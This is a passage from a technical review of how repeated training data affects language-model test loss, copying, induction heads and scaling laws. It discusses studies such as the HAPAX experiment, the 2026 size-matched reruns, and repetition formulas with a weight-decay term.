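A stronger reason for doubt is that one-layer models, which have no induction heads, also showed a hump in test loss when trained on repeated data. Damage to induction heads is therefore not necessary for the hump, though it could add to the harm in deeper models. An explanation that covers both cases would have to be broader. For instance, memorization might interfere with whatever means of copying a model has.

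### Removing the incentive to copy

If copying underlies most in-context learning, a model that copies badly should also be bad at learning other tasks from its input. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that rewarded copying much less. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the same input, they left the prediction of the second token out of the loss. For example, if "urs ley" had already appeared, predicting "ley" after a later "urs" did not count. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, though the model still received them as input. They call the method HAPAX, from the Greek term for a word that occurs only once.

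The intervention reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Accuracy at continuing a repeated random string was 66% lower than in an ordinary model. Only one attention head had a prefix matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads now made the correct token less likely.

Şahin and colleagues trained another model while ignoring the same number of positions, chosen at random, to check that the effect did not come just from training on fewer predictions. This model continued random strings with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

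Once a model has memorized its repeated pool, it learns almost nothing more from those tokens. With 10% repeats, this would remove at most a tenth of its training signal. In the control, losing almost a third at random barely affected copying, so a shortage of useful tokens is an unlikely explanation for the damage that Hernandez and colleagues measured. It seems more likely that memorizing the pool actively interferes with copying.

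### How much in-context learning survived

Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks whose answers a model normally has to produce for itself. Each prompt contained five worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new case. HAPAX averaged 19.5% accuracy, about 95% of the ordinary model's 20.6%.

Even here, some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying. When the task is to label a text as positive or negative, the correct label usually appears somewhere in the examples. The ordinary model scored 64.6% on this task and HAPAX scored 17.4%. When the researchers removed every example that shared the correct answer, the ordinary model fell to 2.7% and HAPAX rose to 36.8%. Across all 34 tasks, HAPAX scored 22.1% on this stricter test and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

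HAPAX did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks with the answer in the prompt. When the task was to choose the first of three listed words, the ordinary model's accuracy was 94.9% and HAPAX's was 19.1%.

Accuracy was low in both models, only 1 or 2% on some translation tasks, so a loss would be hard to detect. When Şahin and colleagues also ignored near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a leading space, average accuracy fell to 10.9%. But this version excluded 52.5% of all tokens, so it probably removed much useful training along with the incentive to copy. The main comparison used a single run of each model, but further runs with other random seeds and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

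Studies that disable heads in finished models have less consistent results. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, disabled the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, and always at least one. In an ordinary model of 1 billion parameters, this lowered average performance on 19 simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4% for the same number of random heads. These tasks include selecting or altering words from the prompt, where copying should help. The measurements are noisy, however, and disabling random heads in the smallest model improved performance by 17%. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) disabled the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia, an openly available language model. Accuracy on combinations that the model had been shown fell from 66% to 26% in one test and from 81% to 56% in another. For combinations it had not been shown, accuracy rose slightly,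 from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%.

Induction heads therefore contribute to some tasks, but their scores don't reliably show how much. Sabry and Belz also trained models on ordinary text mixed with short random strings, each repeated once. At the two smaller sizes, the models formed induction heads in earlier layers than usual. They did not become consistently better at learning from examples, and disabling their induction heads hurt them less than it hurt ordinary models. A lower prefix matching score after training on repeated data might likewise indicate little about other skills.

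### Is the rise in test loss mostly a loss of copying?

Failing to copy can greatly reduce a model's effective size, as calculated from its loss, while leaving some general abilities mostly intact. After 5,000 steps, HAPAX had a validation loss of 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random positions ignored. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a rise of 1.09 nats would be equivalent to shrinking a model from 1 billion parameters to about 18 million. Yet by the end of training, HAPAX did about as well as the ordinary model on the 34 tasks.

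The same difficulty affects the usual measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This measure jumped early in training in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model but got worse in HAPAX. When they counted only tokens that exact copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the models did not differ significantly. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data also reduces how much predictions improve over the course of a text, though it weakens copying more. They described this as harm to general in-context learning, but it could be largely the same loss of copying, measured in another way.

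Worse copying might account for the whole rise in test loss. At the worst repeat count with 10% repeats, the 800-million-parameter model performed like one half its size, a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 nats per token. If about 32% of the test tokens were copyable, as in the training text for HAPAX, their loss would need to rise by only 0.3 to 0.6 nats each to produce this difference. In HAPAX, the equivalent rise was about 3.4 nats. This calculation mixes different corpora and models, and it shows only that worse copying could be enough by itself. To find out how much it contributed, researchers would have to measure the loss on copyable tokens separately from the loss on other tokens, which Hernandez and colleagues do not report.

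HAPAX also differs from training on repeated data in how it may affect the model's capacity. It removes a reason to learn copying without using any capacity, so other skills may even benefit, whereas memorizing a pool of documents may use capacity that any skill would need. Because other abilities survive in HAPAX, copying loss should not be treated as a measure of general skill, but their survival is not evidence that repetition leaves general skill intact.

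### No replication so far

No later study appears to have repeated the 2022 tests of copying or induction heads on models trained with a repeated pool. The closest experiment, by Chudnovsky and colleagues, measured only the loss on held-out text, though their paper mentions the link to induction heads. The finding thus comes from one team's models, all trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect may even change direction depending on when researchers measure it. In toy tasks, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues found in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) that repetition temporarily speeds up the learning of narrowly focused attention, which induction heads need.

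*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated component for copying. They copy random strings better than ordinary models do, with 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. Researchers could test the role of copying directly by training both types on the same pool of repeated data. If the dedicated component kept working and test loss still rose as much as in ordinary models, damaged copying could not be the main cause of the rise.

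## The 2026 reruns with training length matched to model size

The 2022 sweep trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so small models got far more training for their size than large ones. In June 2026, Chudnovsky and colleagues reported a rerun in which the amount of training text was proportional to model size. An intermediate repeat count was again the most harmful. But when each model trained at the repeat count that harmed it most, the largest model wasted the most compute, and the middle sizes did not stand out. (The introduction to the 2026 paper gives the 2022 budget as 300 billion tokens, but a later passage gives 100 billion, as do Hernandez and colleagues.)

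### How the rerun worked

The six models had 34, 48, 63, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters and followed the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The standard training length was 20 tokens per parameter, or 680 million tokens for the smallest model and 6.9 billion for the largest. To see whether training length mattered, Chudnovsky and colleagues also tried 5, 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter. Training the larger models at every length would have taken too much compute, so they trained the 153-million-parameter model only up to 40 tokens per parameter and the largest only at 20. This left 25 combinations of size and length. Each had a baseline run without repeats and a series of runs with different repeat counts, in some cases up to 20,000.

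Repeated text always made up 10% of the training tokens, so for the largest model, a pool repeated 100 times contained 6.9 million tokens. All the text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and the researchers scattered the copies at random among the new documents. They measured test loss on about 150 million tokens of the same corpus, set aside before they chose any pool.

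### Where the damage peaks

Test loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count for every model size. At the peak it was between 1.0% and 4.2% above the baseline, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were broad, and the runs covered only some repeat counts, so Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each series to locate its top. The worst repeat count was about 1,400 for the smallest model and about 155 for the largest. Across all 25 series, the fit was

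worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^−0.96

Doubling the size of a model almost halves the number of repeats that harms it most. The most harmful pool of repeated text grows much faster than the model. The smallest model did worst with a pool of about 50,000 tokens, while the largest, 10 times the size, did worst with about 4.5 million, or 90 times as much text.

Both new peaks fall inside the band of harmful repeat counts from the 2022 sweep, which runs from about 250 to 8,700 copies for a model with 34 million parameters and from about 70 to 2,750 for one with 344 million. Hernandez and colleagues had expected the harmful range to shift in models trained for the compute-optimal length, but Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the worst repeat count for a given model hardly changed between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. Over that range, the pool of repeated data for the smallest model grows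 from about 12,000 to 194,000 tokens at 1,400 copies. For a model of a given size, the repeat count therefore predicts the peak better than pool size does.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its slope. An exponent of −0.96 is much steeper than the −0.56 and −0.50 of the 2022 band, but the two teams probably counted parameters differently. Chudnovsky and colleagues include the embedding tables, which are very large here because the Qwen3 vocabulary has 151,670 tokens and each model has separate input and output tables. Without the tables, the smallest model has 4.9 million parameters and the largest has 169 million, which is 34 times as many instead of 10. The same fall from 1,400 to 155 copies then gives an exponent of about −0.6, close to the 2022 values.

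This choice affects extrapolation. The published fit breaks down at about 62 billion parameters, where the worst repeat count falls below one. With the tables left out, a line through the smallest and largest models does not reach that point until nearly 600 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues accept that the formula cannot be exact for very large models, but they read it as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than compute. Their abstract states that the most damaging amount of repeated data also grows faster than compute. Their own fit contradicts that statement, since the most damaging pool grows as compute to the power 0.93, slightly slower than compute. The pool does grow faster than the number of training tokens, which is why the worst repeat count eventually falls below one. The abstract they submitted to ICML omits the claim about the most damaging amount.

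### How a small rise in loss becomes a third of the compute

To express the damage as wasted compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues first needed to know how loss falls with compute when nothing is repeated. They fitted a curve to the six baselines trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 × C^−0.317

C is training compute in arithmetic operations, and 2.365 nats is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would get below. For a model trained with repeats, the curve gives the compute that a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. Dividing this by the compute the model used gives the useful share, and one minus that share is the compute-equivalent loss. A value of 0.33 means a third of the compute was wasted.

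The largest model trained with about 1.42 × 10^19 operations. The curve predicts a loss of 2.93 nats for that much compute, which is 0.56 above the floor. At the worst repeat count, the loss was about 3.01 nats, or 0.64 above the floor. The total loss was only 2.6% higher than predicted, but the part above the floor, which is the only part more compute can reduce, was 13.5% higher. The compute needed to reach a given loss varies as the part above the floor to the power −1/0.317, or about −3.15. Since 1.135^−3.15 is about 0.67, a run without repeats would have reached the same loss with about two-thirds of the compute.

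The table below lists the six values at 20 tokens per parameter. The last two columns show the rise in loss that each value implies, based on the published curve.

| Parameters | Compute-equivalent loss | Implied rise in nats | Implied rise in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.19 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| 48 million | 0.19 | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| 63 million | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 93 million | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
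| 153 million | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 344 million | 0.33 | 0.08 | 2.6 |

Some of this effect comes from missing text. If the copies taught the model nothing and did no harm, the run would perform like one with about 90% of the compute, a compute-equivalent loss of 0.10. That is about half of the value for the smallest model but less than a third of the value for the largest. Missing text can also explain why the loss did not return to the baseline at the highest repeat counts. The median peak was only 1.8% above the higher end of its series, so roughly 1.3% of extra loss remained. Losing a tenth of the compute would raise the loss by 0.7% to 1.7%, depending on the model. A tiny pool repeated thousands of times therefore seems to do little harm beyond the tokens it wastes, as in 2022.

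The damage at the peak was also milder than in 2022, when the 800-million-parameter model performed like one half its size. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 0.08-nat rise in loss is equivalent to shrinking a 344-million-parameter model by about a third and training it on the same text. This comparison is rough because the formula was fitted to a different corpus.

### Do larger models suffer more?

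The damage from repeated data grows with model size when measured in compute, but shrinks by more than half from the smallest model to the largest when measured in nats. According to the fitted curve, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.48 nats for the smallest model and by only 0.11 for the largest, so the largest model needs a much bigger increase in compute to make up the same loss.

Compute is the better measure for a developer deciding whether to remove duplicates, because compute directly costs money. If the question is whether memorization displaces other skills, it is less clear that a large model whose loss rises by 0.08 nats is harmed more than a small one whose loss rises by 0.17. Mid-sized models are not clearly the worst on either measure.

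The 2022 finding about mid-sized models compares models at the same repeat count, whereas the table gives each model's value at its own worst count. Those counts range from 155 copies for the largest model to 1,400 for the smallest. The fit estimates that 500 copies is the worst count for a model of about 96 million parameters, near the middle of the range, so a mid-sized model could still be the worst affected at that count. A larger model could also be the worst affected, because larger models waste more compute at their worst counts and recover only partly at higher ones. The matched runs confirm that the worst repeat count falls as models grow, but the values in the table do not show whether mid-sized models still suffer most when the repeat count is fixed.

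### Weaknesses of the rerun

Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so they cannot say how much the results would vary by chance. This is a particular problem at high repeat counts, where the pool contains very few documents. They cut documents off at 2,048 tokens, so the worst pool for the smallest model could have as few as 24 documents, and a different random selection might do more or less harm. The consistent pattern across 25 series is good evidence that a peak exists, but weaker evidence of its exact position or height. The largest model contributes only one series, and without it the fit would cover less than a fivefold range of sizes.

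The values for wasted compute depend on a curve with three constants fitted to six points. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the figure of 0.33 changed little when they left out any one point. On their curve, the largest model's baseline is 0.56 nats above the floor and the smallest model's is 2.45 above it, so the values are more uncertain for the larger models. They suggest the opposite, that the smaller models' values are more uncertain because their losses are closer to the floor. The curve misses the baselines by up to about 0.015 nats. An error of that size would move the result for the largest model to anywhere between 0.28 and 0.38, but would change the result for the smallest by less than 0.02. The increase with model size is larger than these errors, but the figure of 0.33 is approximate.

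The large embedding tables also make the match between training length and model size imperfect. They hold 85% of the parameters in the smallest model and 51% in the largest. Excluding embeddings, the smallest model trained on about 138 tokens per parameter and the largest on 41, so the rerun greatly reduces the imbalance of the 2022 sweep but does not remove it. All six models also have 32 attention heads of the same width. As a result, attention accounts for about 95% of the non-embedding parameters in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with about a third in a standard transformer. The researchers did not tune the learning rate separately for each size, which could make some models look more vulnerable than they are.

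The models were only lightly regularized, with a weight decay of 0.01, and it is uncertain whether more would have helped. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lovelace and colleagues cut their estimate of overfitting by about 70% at high repeat counts by increasing weight decay tenfold, though this made models trained without repeats somewhat worse. In their own experiments, Jha and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.4 and found differences no larger than noise. Strong dropout greatly reduced the harm from heavy repetition but made models worse when there was little repetition. Neither team tested these methods on a small repeated pool mixed into mostly new text at a fixed training length, so the peaks in the rerun may be higher than a developer who uses dropout would see.

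The rerun did not test copying or induction heads. However, Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so such a peak can occur without damage to attention heads.

### Drawing all the text from a limited pool

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, a team that shared some members with this one, had reported a related experiment in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* in March 2026. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters for the compute-optimal length, but did not reserve most of the budget for new text. They drew every training document at random from a fixed pool of between 100,000 and 100 million documents, returning each one to the pool so it could be drawn again. For comparison, they trained models on text with almost no repeats.

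Small models did almost as well with a limited pool as with unlimited text. The extra loss grew quickly in larger models and was greatest with the pool of 100,000 documents. A developer who used small models to predict a large model's loss would therefore underestimate it if all the models were trained on the same limited pool.

The larger models also repeated each document more often, so this result does not show that they tolerate repetition less well. The largest model trained on about ten times as many tokens as the smallest, drawn from the same pool. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model trained on each of the 100,000 documents about 7 times and the largest about 69 times. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that about four passes through a dataset did almost no harm, so the smallest model would have been near the safe range and the largest far outside it. A fairer comparison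 would give the largest model a pool ten times the size.

Kazdan and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the number of repeats is not the whole explanation. They fitted the extra loss, as a fraction of the loss without repeats, with the formula

Δ = a × C^β × K^−γ

where C is compute, K is the number of documents in the pool, and a, β and γ are fitted constants. The loss predictions were off by 0.77% on average. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the number of documents drawn grows as the square root of compute. If only the average number of repeats mattered, β would therefore have to be half of γ. With that restriction, the formula badly underestimated the damage to the largest run with the smallest pool. Larger models may thus suffer more from the same number of repeats, but the restricted formula could also fail because damage accelerates as repeats accumulate.

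Jha and colleagues separate the two factors better. They trained models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and had each go through its entire dataset the same number of times. The loss rose slightly at 8 passes and steeply beyond 64, then fell again after a worst repeat count. Larger models began to overfit after fewer passes. Training the smallest models on 80 tokens per parameter did not change the pattern. These results, from mostly different researchers, support the conclusion that the worst repeat count falls with model size even when training length is matched. However, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that the best repeat count for a scarce domain rises mildly with model size.

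### When translations act like duplicates

Kazdan and colleagues also examine what counts as a repeat. A French translation of an English article shares few tokens with the original, so ordinary deduplication will keep both. A small model may learn mostly about English words from the original and French words from the translation. A stronger model that already handles both languages may learn much the same facts from each, so the second text adds little.

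To test this, the researchers compared gradients. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which training on that document would move the model. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers took 1,000 English documents, translated them into Chinese, French and German, and made damaged versions by changing 5% of the characters, dropping 5% of the words or capitalizing every other letter. They compared the gradient of each translated or damaged version with that of its original, using pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

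In weak models, the gradients of some altered documents were no closer to those of the originals than the gradients of unrelated English documents. Language and capitalization affected gradient similarity more than meaning did in these models. In stronger models, the gradients of altered documents were consistently closer to those of their originals than the gradients of unrelated documents were. The same change occurred during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps. Kazdan and colleagues expect paraphrases to behave the same way but did not test any.

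They estimate the cost with a formula for the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of training documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the gradient that comes from meaning instead of wording. With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, a weak model with ρ = 0.1 learns as much as it would from 5 million independent documents. A stronger model with ρ = 0.5 learns only as much from the same documents as it would from 1.7 million independent ones.

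Larger models may also encounter more such near-duplicates because they train on more text. Kazdan and colleagues used a separate model to represent the meaning of about 190 million documents as vectors, then measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbor. As they sampled more documents, the neighbors got closer at a predictable rate until the sample reached tens of millions of documents, and then much faster. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the speedup began at about a tenth of that sample size.

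The gradient evidence makes it plausible that stronger models gain less from a translation, but it does not show that translations do the same kind of damage as exact copies. Two documents can have similar gradients and still differ in ways that help a model generalize. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they trained on exact copies as a worst-case substitute.

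The substitute also cannot test their explanation for why larger models suffer more. They attribute part of the growing damage in those runs to a rise in ρ. But two exact copies have identical gradients in any model, so ρ for them is 1 at every model size. Something else must explain why exact copies harm large models more, such as a greater ability to memorize them. Testing the effect of meaning would require training small and large models on the same mix of originals and translations, with a control group trained on unrelated documents in the same languages.

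## Studies of deliberate repetition, and why they disagree about model size

Developers who repeat text on purpose usually have too little of a kind they value, such as German web pages or mathematics, and need to know how many passes through it still help. Several teams have studied this since 2023, and none reports that mid-sized models suffer most. Most find that larger models overfit sooner, but one team finds that they can tolerate slightly more repetition. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team kept constant as it changed model size and which text it used to measure the loss.

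### Going through a whole corpus several times

Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes through a dataset do almost no harm, and this became a widely used rule. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and also found no significant differences in average scores on 19 language tasks up to about four passes.

They described the declining value of repeats as an effective amount of data:

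D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes means R = 3. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. With 1 billion unique tokens, four passes are equivalent to 3.7 billion new tokens, 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5 billion, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 billion.

This formula cannot represent harm from repetition. As R grows, D′ levels off, so the predicted loss levels off too and never rises. But the loss did rise for some of the team's own models. With 44 passes, for example, it rose midway through training and ended far above the prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues left such rises out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent them.

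Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far regularization helps when models are limited to 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, models with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes over the data. Even with the best learning rate and number of passes for each size, the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, ended with a higher loss than one with 600 million.

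The result changed when they tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two largest sizes. Loss now fell steadily as models grew, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. This gives 3.78 nats for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. A single training setting had therefore decided whether the largest model did worse than a smaller one. Even with this tuning, the two largest models did best with 8 passes and the two smaller ones with 16.

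### A penalty for repeated text

Lovelace and colleagues added the missing harm to the Chinchilla law as a separate term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms treat every pass as new text, since U(1 + R) is the total number of training tokens. The last term is the penalty for repetition:

- R is again the number of repeats after the first pass. It is 0 for a single pass, and the penalty then disappears.
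- N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. A larger model, or a smaller dataset, gives the model more room to memorize each token.
- P is a constant fitted to the training runs. It equals the extra loss from one repeat when the model has one parameter per unique token. With a weight decay of 0.1, it was 0.02305 nats.

A model of 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens has an R of 7 and an N/U of 1.25, so the penalty is 0.02305 × 7 × 1.25, or 0.20 nats. The extra passes also reduce the third term from 1.41 to 0.58. The total falls from 3.90 nats after one pass to 3.27 after eight, so repetition helps a great deal here despite the penalty. Training on 1.6 billion tokens of new text, the same amount in total, would have given 3.07.

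Each pass adds the same penalty but a smaller benefit than the last. The two balance at between eight and nine passes for this model, and at about three for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on the same 200 million tokens. Under this formula, larger models overfit sooner when the amount of unique text is fixed.

A more flexible version of the penalty, P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, has four fitted constants. It gives 0.135 nats for the worked case, so the simple version overstates the harm there by about half. Because δ is about 1.7, each additional repeat adds a larger penalty than the one before. Among runs with repeats, the flexible version accounts for 99% of the variation in loss, compared with 95% for the simple version and 58% for the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues.

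Both versions increase without limit as N grows, so neither could produce a peak at middle sizes. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that their law leaves out double descent. They fitted it to runs on repeated data with models of 25 to 500 million parameters and at most 16 passes, a range in which harm was still increasing.

The new law also reversed Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute on more passes rather than on more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. Using their law, they chose a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reached a loss of 2.88 nats. The model chosen with the older formula had 950 million parameters and seven passes, and reached 2.96 nats.

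They traced the conflict to the constants in the older formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from the original Chinchilla experiments, but the constants accounted for only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. Refitting them raised this to 99% and shifted the recommendation towards larger models with fewer passes. The reanalysis does not explain why a model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended reached a lower loss than the recommended one.

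### Weight decay as a remedy

Because P sums up the harm in one number, it can show how much a training setting helps. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their sweep with stronger weight decay:

| Weight decay | P | Penalty in the worked case (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 0.06 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, while switching from general web text to educational pages changed it by only 5%.

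Strong weight decay raised the estimated floor on the loss, E, from 1.84 nats at a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0, so it is a poor choice for a developer with plenty of new text. With 250 million unique tokens, however, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that a weight decay of 1.0 would give a lower loss than the standard setting from about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, it gave a loss of 3.01 nats, compared with 3.14 for the standard setting, with the model size and number of passes chosen separately for each.

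The best weight decay also depends on model size. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of passes. They found that the best weight decay grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.398 and as the number of passes to the power 0.66. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 2.5 times as much weight decay, and so does a model trained for four times as many passes.

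An experiment that uses the same weight decay for all model sizes is therefore likely to regularize its largest models too little, which makes them look more vulnerable to repetition than they would with stronger weight decay. This applies to all the sweeps by Lovelace and colleagues, and probably to the 2026 rerun by Chudnovsky and colleagues, which used a weight decay of 0.01. Baron and colleagues show that the setting can matter a lot. With the fixed settings from Lovelace and colleagues and 100 million unique tokens, the best predicted loss stops improving at 10^18 to 10^19 operations and then gets worse as compute grows.

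Their own recipe keeps improving, partly because it also trains several models separately and averages their predictions. Kim and colleagues had also found this averaging effective. With 200 million tokens, averaging two models of 300 million parameters worked better than training one of 600 million. Averaging more models usually reduces overfitting, whereas adding parameters to a single model speeds it up.

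In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned the weight decay, learning rate and length of training separately for models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tuning reduced loss substantially, from 3.88 to 3.42 nats for a model of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens. Even with this tuning, reducing the dataset from 400 million tokens raised loss more for larger models, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same increase at every size.

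Overfitting may not fully explain why repetition affects larger models more. A larger model can learn more from new text, so it may lose more when it gets only repeats, even if the repeats themselves do no harm. The largest model still had the lowest loss.

### Repeating a scarce domain within fresh text

A developer with little German text can train on a mix of German and other text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of target text into generic text that never repeated. The target was usually German, but they also tried French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the best-rated part of a web corpus.

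When German was the target, the best repeat count reached 15 to 20, several times the old rule of about four passes. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the generic text, which keeps supplying new examples and slows memorization. The same reasoning favors mixing a specialist corpus into pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning, where no generic text slows memorization.

The repeat count was a better predictor of when overfitting would begin than the share of German in the mix. A given share could be safe with 1 billion German tokens and harmful with 50 million, because the smaller set repeats 20 times as often. The best repeat count was also higher for longer training runs. In a test with both Wikipedia and scientific papers as targets, the count did not have to be exact. A wide range of counts did about as well as a run with the ideal mix and 10% less compute.

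With 100 million German tokens making up 20% of training, the larger models eventually overfitted, while the smallest leveled off or kept improving. Although the larger models in these runs overfitted sooner, they did not end up worse. Before overfitting, they reached a lower loss than the smaller models ever did, and when the researchers chose the best mix for each size, larger models did better at every training length.

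Sometimes a developer can avoid repetition by accepting slightly worse text. Sedova and colleagues got only 26 million tokens from the top 1% of web documents, as ranked by a quality filter. After 30 billion training tokens, the best mix with this set had a loss of 2.80 nats on high-quality text. Using the next 9% of documents instead lowered the loss to 2.33, because the larger set had to be repeated far less.

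Sedova and colleagues also fitted a formula that counts generic tokens in full and gives repeated target tokens a declining value. At a single model size, its predictions accounted for 95% of the weighted variation in later German losses. This fell to 65% when they fitted the formula to smaller models and applied it to the largest, so the effect of model size is among the less certain parts of their account.

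### Fixed training tokens or fixed tokens per parameter

Li and colleagues found opposite relationships between model size and the best repeat count by changing only how they allotted training text. The best count fell towards one as models grew when every model trained on the same number of tokens, but rose slightly with size when every model received the same number of tokens per parameter (more than 100).

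The two designs differ in how N/U, the ratio of model size to unique text, changes as models grow. With a fixed amount of text, doubling the model doubles N/U. In the second design, Li and colleagues set the unique domain text at a fixed share of the training budget, between 2.5% and 10%, so the text grew in proportion to the model and N/U stayed the same.

They tested four domains separately and filled the rest of the training data with unrepeated web text. The best repeat count was about 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Domain mattered much more than model size. Across all settings, the best count had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss reached and 0.40 with model size. Text that models can predict more accurately therefore tolerates more repetition.

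Sedova and colleagues' results may fit this pattern better than their summary suggests. They report that larger models do best with fewer repeats, but they compare models after the same number of training tokens. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter. If those shares apply to the end of training, the smaller model went through the German text about 19 times and the larger one about 20 times. The best repeat count would then hardly depend on model size when tokens per parameter are held fixed.

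The two teams still disagree about how much repetition is best. For Wikipedia, the formula from Sedova and colleagues gave 35 repeats in one experiment, ten times the figure from Li and colleagues. The amount of domain text available is a likely reason. In the German example, 50 million tokens were only 0.5% of the smaller model's token budget, whereas Li and colleagues always had at least 2.5%. In the test with Wikipedia and scientific papers, Sedova and colleagues found that about 30 repeats worked best with their smallest sets and fewer than 7 with their largest. However, Li and colleagues varied the amount of domain text fourfold and saw almost no effect.

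The harm from repetition does not always rise with model size when tokens per parameter are held fixed. Jha and colleagues also held this ratio fixed and found the opposite trend, though they repeated the whole dataset, so no fresh text slowed the memorization. Regularization could also explain part of the difference. In the flexible formula from Lovelace and colleagues, if unique text grows in proportion to model size N, the penalty for a given number of passes varies as N^(κ(1−γ)). At a weight decay of 0.1, this is N^0.49, so a tenfold larger model has about three times the penalty. At 1.0, the exponent is −0.05, and the penalty hardly changes with size.

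Li and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 in the attention layers and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and Li and colleagues found that lowering it earlier made overfitting begin after fewer repeats. Their choices may therefore have made larger models look less vulnerable to repetition, although the researchers did not test whether the effect of model size changes under another learning-rate schedule.

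### Loss on the repeated domain and loss on other text

The studies of scarce domains mainly measure loss on new text from the repeated domain, where repetition helps as well as harms. If a developer has mathematical text equal to 5% of the training budget and trains on it five times, mathematics makes up 25% of training instead of 5%. The model may get better at new mathematical problems even while it memorizes some it has already seen. The best repeat count is the point beyond which another repetition would do more harm than good.

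In the 2022 sweep and its 2026 rerun, by contrast, the repeated pool was a random sample of the corpus and filled a fixed share of training. More copies therefore did not expose the model to more of a subject it needed to learn, and the rise in test loss measured harm to its predictions on general text. The repeat count can be well above the best level for German and still far below the level that most harms those general predictions.

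Li and colleagues come closer to this question in a further experiment. They fixed the total share of mathematics, so more repeats meant fewer unique mathematical tokens while the amount of web text stayed the same. Loss on new mathematical text rose only slightly between one and four repeats. In the same test with Wikipedia, two repeats did modest harm and more did much greater harm. But repeating mathematics one, two or four times changed loss on scientific papers and news only slightly, and in no consistent direction.

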